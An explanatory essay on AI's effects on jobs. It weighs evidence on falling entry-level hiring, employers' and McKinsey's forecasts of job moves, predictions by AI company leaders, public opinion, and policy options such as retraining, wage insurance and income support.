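People also learn on the job, and payroll records are the most detailed evidence on whether employers still want beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There is no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

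Young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because layoffs rose. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their own work. Young people's employment also fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from courses and textbooks, while experienced workers' employment rose in those that rely on practice and mentoring.

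In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. Counting them added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

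Both findings can be true. If 19 of every 100 graduates who would once have become junior analysts now work in restaurants instead, young people's employment in that exposed occupation falls by 19%, but unemployment doesn't change. The payroll data are consistent with this, because total employment at ages 22–25 fell by only 1.9%. Fairlie and Wu also leave out people enrolled in school, so their figures miss graduates who avoid a bad job market by starting a master's degree. A better test would be whether more graduates are taking jobs that don't require a degree.

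The payroll figure may also overstate what happened nationally, because ADP's data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The survey estimate is also consistent with no gap.

The cause is also uncertain. In a review of the early research, Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups premature and lists other possible causes, such as pandemic over-hiring and remote work. It also cites evidence that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections. Accounting for interest rates barely changes their estimate, and the pandemic boom in exposed occupations had already reversed by November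 2022, yet the gap kept growing for more than three years afterward. But accounting for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. That could mean something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI is replacing what colleges teach. The gap is probably real, but it is still unclear how large it is nationally and how much of it AI caused.

### Who pays for learning on the job

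A decline in junior hiring matters to employers as well as to the people who miss out on a first job. Junior staff learn by doing simple work that employers are willing to pay for, and some of them later become experts. If AI does that work, it may remove the early stages of this training even though employers still need experts.

Suppose a firm pays a junior analyst $60,000 a year and spends $10,000 worth of senior staff time teaching them. The analyst does routine work worth $70,000, so the firm breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $20,000, the analyst's work is worth only that much to the firm, which then loses $50,000 a year by keeping them. The firm might accept that loss if it could count on keeping the analyst once they were trained, but the analyst can leave for a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that, for this reason, trainees pay for skills they can use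 at any firm by accepting low wages while they learn. In this example, the analyst would have to work for $10,000 a year for the firm to break even, which few people could afford.

In a model by Singh and colleagues, a firm keeps people involved in work that AI does better because it needs someone who can step in when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, since they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm may use opportunities to learn to attract staff. These opportunities are worth most to people who are already skilled, so beginners could get the least practice.

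Cline (2026) argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that AI disrupts the supervised drafting and research through which lawyers develop judgment. Employers could protect some of that practice. Singh and colleagues mention requiring trainees to handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and Shell's rule that early-career staff must frame a problem before using AI. Such rules help people who already have a job, but they make juniors more expensive to employ. A public subsidy for apprenticeships would address that cost more directly, but it would be worth paying only if the senior jobs survive, and AI may learn to do those too.

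### Judging career advice

"Learn to code" was popular career advice in the 2010s. The nonprofit Code.org began promoting it in 2013, the number of US computer science degrees roughly doubled over the next decade, and in 2019 Joe Biden said that coal miners could learn to program. It was good advice for many people. The median US software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But in 2023, 6.1% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed, compared with about 3% of recent art history graduates, according to the New York Fed. AI coding tools were still limited then, so they probably don't explain most of that difference.

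Those tools are much better now. Singh and colleagues report that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, which engineers then approve, up from about half in late 2025. Companies still need people who can specify software and notice when it is wrong, which favors experienced engineers over someone who has just finished a three-month coding course. Demand for software could grow enough to create more jobs for beginners, but those jobs might pay less, as inventory clerks' jobs did after machines took over the expert tasks. Coding skills may become more common but count for less as a qualification.

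In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark suggested that young people ask whether a career requires social intelligence, involves creativity and clever solutions, and takes place in an unpredictable environment. The creativity question has held up worst. In 2017 Tegmark included programmer and lawyer among the relatively safe careers, but Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patent applications drafted by AI, according to current and former in-house lawyers at Google and Meta. Tegmark also advised future lawyers to avoid reviewing documents and aim to advise clients and argue in court, but many lawyers learn to do that work by reviewing documents first.

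Care work and skilled trades do better on the other two questions. An electrician works in a different building every week, and a nurse has to calm a frightened patient. The most secure of these jobs mostly don't require a degree. In the data Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, college graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI. Robots may eventually make these jobs less secure. Waymo's driverless cars already carry passengers through unpredictable city traffic with lower crash rates than human drivers. Rewiring an old house also requires dexterity in cramped spaces, so it may take longer to automate.

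Pay and entry requirements are more immediate limits. The median electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024 and the median registered nurse about $94,000, compared with $49,500 for all US workers. Home health and personal care aides, who need little training and are in great demand, earned about $35,000. The better-paid jobs are slow to enter. Electricians typically spend four or five years as apprentices, and US nursing schools turned away more than 65,000 qualified applications in 2023, largely because they lacked teachers and clinical placements.

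The trades are also small. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. If just 200,000 displaced office workers joined them, the number of electricians would grow by a quarter and their pay would probably fall, even if AI automated none of their work. Wangers (2026) argues in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* that telling white-collar workers to learn a trade ignores the financial and emotional strain of starting again.

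## Forecasts, public opinion and policy

The trades might absorb a few hundred thousand office workers, but not ten million. Forecasts of how many people will need a new occupation vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Some report employers' plans, some are based on economic models, and others only estimate how many jobs contain tasks that AI could do.

### What employers expect

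The World Economic Forum asks large employers which trends will affect them, which roles will grow or shrink, and which skills will change, then uses a model to scale their answers up to the whole world. The latest edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), draws on more than 1,500 employers with 24 million workers. It forecasts that the world will gain 217 million jobs and lose 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6% of current employment. The forecast attributes more gains and more losses to AI than to any other trend, but the two almost cancel out. Gibson (2026), in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*, puts them at about 19 million jobs gained and 18 million lost.

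Employers also expect 40% of workers' core skills to change by 2032, about the same share as in the previous survey. They think 64 of every 100 workers will need training. They expect to train 31 of these for their current jobs and 19 for different ones. The other 14, up from 11 in 2025, probably won't get the training they need.

The survey also suggests that moving to the most similar job often won't protect workers whose roles are declining. Among the roles most similar to a declining one, 44% are also declining. Employers expect to cut 11 million cashier jobs, and Gibson reports that no similar role in the survey is growing. Web developers face a 22% decline, but their skills are close to those of full-stack engineers, who are in growing demand.

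The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) is based on the expectations of big companies, whose workers make up less than 2% of the world's workforce. The largest gain it predicts is 12 million agricultural jobs, although most of the world's farms are small family businesses that such a survey can't reach. The Forum's totals also vary widely between editions. Its 2020 report forecast a net gain of 12 million jobs over five years, its 2023 report a net loss of 14 million, and its 2025 report a net gain of 78 million. Changes in coverage explain part of this variation, but a government would be unwise to base its training budget on the headline total.

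### How McKinsey counts the moves

The consulting firm McKinsey estimates, task by task, how much of each occupation's working time machines could take over, and then how quickly employers will use them. In 2025 it calculated that existing technology could automate about 57% of US work hours, but Fortune (2025) notes that this measures technical potential. Any likely job loss is much smaller, because an employer that automates half of a clerk's tasks may give the clerk other work.

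*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) models the US labor market to 2035. In its base case, automation removes work equivalent to about 36 million jobs, while an aging population, rising living standards, construction, the AI industry and occupations not yet imagined add more than 40 million. Much of this change happens within occupations, but about 11 million people, or 7% of employees, may need to change occupation. That estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how far automation reduces their demand for labor.

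The model then grades the routes out of each declining occupation by four conditions: whether the new occupation needs people, how many of its skills the worker already has, whether pay holds up, and how long any legally required credential takes to earn. According to a summary by Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part*, about 14% of those who must move have a direct route, with no pay cut and less than six months of training. Another 41% face up to two years of retraining. The remaining 45% have what McKinsey calls an unpaved route, with large skill gaps, lower pay or additional credentials in the way. Applied to 11 million people, those shares are roughly 1.5 million, 4.5 million and 5 million. (McKinsey's "one in seven" are people who need little retraining, whereas the Forum's "one in seven" are people who need training and probably won't get it.)

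Some of the 11 million would stay in a related field. But an average of 770,000 a year would have to leave their field altogether, 3.6 times the historical rate, according to *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026), an article by two McKinsey partners. In one example, an administrative assistant becomes a project manager. The assistant already plans, schedules and documents decisions, and such tasks make up about 58% of a project manager's work. The move brings a large raise, but many employers ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about 20% of the skills a home health aide needs, and most jobs in that field pay badly.

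The project manager example also shows a weakness in measuring routes by shared skills. McKinsey expects automation to take over up to 80% of the hours worked in office support. If AI can do an assistant's planning and scheduling, it can probably do much of the same work for a project manager, so the skills that make the move easy may also make the new job less secure. A route with less overlap could be harder to follow but lead to a more secure job.

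Credentials are the most common barrier, since about 85% of growing jobs ask for one. The law requires it for 38% of growing jobs, and employers prefer it for the other 47%. Catlin argues that employers could drop many of these preferences and test applicants' skills instead. That would cost far less than sending people back to college. It would let the assistant compete for the project manager's job sooner but would not create more of those jobs.

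Ramírez and colleagues describe their figures as model outputs, not measurements. The result depends heavily on the assumption of 40 million new jobs, some of them in occupations that don't exist yet. This assumption is reasonable for the next few years, since new occupations have appeared after earlier technologies, but Ford and Tegmark dispute it.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and reorganizing workforces, and the Forum depends on fees from large companies. We can't infer from this whether their numbers are too high or too low, because both alarming and reassuring forecasts can attract clients. McKinsey's competitor Boston Consulting Group estimated in April 2026 that AI could eliminate up to 25 million US jobs within five years (Boak, 2026, *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*).

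### Exposure and adult skills

International organizations have mostly avoided forecasting job losses. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, and that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could benefit from it. In January 2026 it still put the global share near 40%. The International Labour Organization (ILO) reported in 2025 that one worker in four worked in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% were in the highest exposure category. The ILO expects AI to change most exposed jobs rather than eliminate them.

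The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published test results in December 2024 showing that 18% of adults lacked even basic proficiency in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Over the previous decade, adult literacy had improved significantly in only two countries, Finland and Denmark. A plan to move millions of people into more demanding work therefore has to help many of them with reading and arithmetic before they can begin an occupational course.

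These methods can identify occupations under pressure and plausible alternatives for the workers in them. But none of them tracks people who lose a job, retrain and look for another, so they can't show that a course will get someone into a new occupation. They also describe economies in which people still do most of the work, so they can't show what training would be worth under AGI.

### What the heads of AI companies predict

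The starkest forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the United States, that would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work at once. By contrast, the 11 million people in McKinsey's forecast would change occupation over a decade, and many might never be unemployed.

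In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that adjustment will be harder this time because AI is improving quickly and across many kinds of thinking at once. Someone who loses a junior job in finance may find that similar jobs in law and consulting are disappearing too, which is also a reason to doubt that retraining will be enough. Amodei mostly proposes other responses: better data, persuading companies to use AI to do more instead of cutting staff, reassigning employees, philanthropy and higher taxes on the winners.

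Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that whole classes of jobs would go away but people would find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it can't afford today. When the OpenAI Foundation helped fund a national retraining effort in June 2026, he called helping people through these changes "one of the most important things to start thinking through now," according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

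Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious about numbers. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI to begin affecting internships and entry-level jobs that year, and he advised students to get very good at using AI tools. A few months earlier in Athens, he had said that learning how to learn would be the most important skill. That is sensible advice for a student but little help to a 50-year-old bookkeeper who needs an income next month.

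All three know more than most people about what their systems will soon be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly employers will reorganize or how well adults retrain. They also benefit when investors believe that AI will do a great deal of paid work.

### What the public expects

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the roughly 1,000 AI experts Pew also surveyed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The two polls don't show a trend, because Pew measured expectations and Reuters/Ipsos measured concern.

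People are less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. In an October 2024 Pew survey of about 5,300 workers, only 32% expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. This could be a problem for training programs, since people who don't expect to lose their jobs have little reason to prepare.

In 2016, Pew asked about 5,000 adults how much responsibility various groups had for making sure workers have the right skills. About 72% said individuals had a lot of responsibility, while 49% said the same of employers and 35% of the federal government. The question did not mention AI or layoffs, so people might answer differently about a worker whose employer had just replaced them with software.

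### Who pays, and what workers get

Technology companies have mostly promised courses. In 2025 Microsoft said it would help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years, and OpenAI said it would certify 10 million Americans by 2030. More than 25 technology companies have pledged to expand AI access, training and job pathways for 120 million workers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Reskilling Revolution on Track to Reach over 850 Million People* (2026).

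The World Economic Forum's Reskilling Revolution aims to give a billion people better education, skills and economic opportunities by 2030. The Forum's *Reskilling Revolution* refers to commitments "expected to reach" more than 856 million people, and an earlier total from the World Economic Forum (2024) combined results to date with partners' promises. People can therefore be counted before they receive anything, and the help need not be retraining for a new job. By comparison, the Forum's network of 45 national and regional programs supports 14.8 million people.

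Critics of such pledges object that completing a course is not the same as getting a job. The evaluations of sector programs support this objection. A certificate may still help someone who already has a job use AI better, but the companies don't guarantee an interview, a wage or an income during the course.

The nonprofit RAISE US tries to avoid this problem by judging itself on whether workers find and keep good jobs. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched it in June 2026 with more than $500 million from companies and foundations. By late October its commitments exceeded $735 million, according to Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*. It is working with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah on apprenticeships, career guidance, support for displaced workers who want to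 start businesses, and incentives for employers to retrain staff instead of laying them off.

In PYMNTS's *New Bipartisan Non-Profit Aims to Ease AI-Driven Workforce Transition* (2026), Raimondo concedes that traditional retraining is often ineffective, and Holcomb says even $1 billion would not meet the need. In the same article, Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI says he thinks state pilots are a good way to learn what works for different workers. A typical training slot costs $13,000, so $735 million would pay for about 57,000 places, and the non-profit will matter mainly if governments copy what it learns. Its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) points out that the AI labs are funding a response to harm that their technology could cause. The non-profit says no corporate money will fund its policy research.

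Federal action has been smaller and also centers on training. The Labor Department and the National Science Foundation have proposed up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territory hubs, or about $4 million each, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. A 2025 law extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. To qualify, a course must place at least 70% of its graduates in jobs. This is a better test than counting certificates, but it measures only whether graduates find jobs.

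In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The bill would improve data on these layoffs but would not fund training or income support. President Trump has shown little concern about displacement. He said in June 2026 that the biggest problem was "getting the people" to fill jobs, according to Boak. Raimondo told the same reporter that she had little hope that Congress would act boldly in the next few years.

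China relies more on the state. Its government aims to subsidize more than 30 million training places between 2025 and 2027, and Beijing's schools began teaching at least eight hours of AI a year in 2025. The training target counts enrollments, so it has the same weakness as the company pledges. But Chinese workers may have more protection from dismissal. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities publicized in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a map-data worker just because AI had taken over the work. They said employers should first consider retraining or another position.

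American unions also want training, but they want a say before the technology arrives. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, called in 2025 for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI and a training system that workers help to shape. Its president, Liz Shuler, advises RAISE US and argues in the Rockefeller Foundation release that forcing AI on workers "puts us all at risk." In 2023, Las Vegas casino workers won contract guarantees of advance notice of new technology, training, and $2,000 in severance for each year of service if the technology eliminates their jobs. Only about one US worker in ten belongs to a union, so few could enforce such a contract.

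### Training or protection

Supporters of retraining over payments argue that retraining can restore a career, while a payment replaces only part of the lost income. McKinsey's forecast supports this view because it implies there will be plenty of jobs for people who can move into them. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and that governments should respond with targeted, adaptable programs instead of sweeping intervention. If most workers keep their jobs, paying everyone would be an expensive way to help the few who don't.

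But workers need something to live on while they train. Suppose an assistant who earned $48,000 can take a $36,000 job now, or train for two years for one that pays $60,000. Even if the course is free, she gives up $72,000 in wages and needs three years in the better job to catch up. If the government pays her $24,000 a year while she studies, she catches up in one year. Catlin notes that people with children or little savings may reasonably turn down training that would pay off over ten years. Most states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, which is too short for the 41% who may need up to two years of retraining.

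The example also shows why income support and training work better together. Without support, the course leaves the assistant worse off if AI takes over her new job within three years of her finishing. Support shortens that period to one year. The faster AI improves, the more a government has to share that risk if it wants people to retrain.

Wage insurance instead pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. If the assistant took the $36,000 job, a payment of half her lost wages would add $6,000 a year. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered such payments to some workers over 50. Benjamin Hyman and two colleagues found in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and they calculated that the scheme paid for itself. But wage insurance rewards people for taking a job quickly, so it may discourage long courses, and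 it doesn't help people who can't find a job. It suits a 30-year-old less well than an older worker with few years left to recover the cost of training.

Slower deployment would reduce the number of people who need help. McKinsey's range of 6 million to 16 million job moves depends largely on the speed of automation, and no training program could plausibly handle the 10 million difference. Slower change would also let more people leave declining jobs by retiring. But customers would wait longer for cheaper goods and services, and companies elsewhere may automate first and take the business. A less drastic option is short-time compensation, which RAISE US plans to test. With this arrangement, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay.

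Another gap in notice periods, severance and limits on dismissal is that they protect only people who already have jobs. Young people have lost ground mainly through reduced hiring, which these rules don't prevent. Strong protection could even make employers more reluctant to hire beginners. Subsidized apprenticeships would help young people more.

Autor, who also advises RAISE US, says in the Rockefeller Foundation release that competition from Chinese imports showed that "get a new job" is "not a viable policy." Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Governments could act without settling on a forecast by tying support to the unemployment rate. US law already lengthens unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high, and Congress could apply the same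 rule to income support for workers in approved training. Spending would then stay low if McKinsey's forecast is right and rise automatically if Amodei's is.
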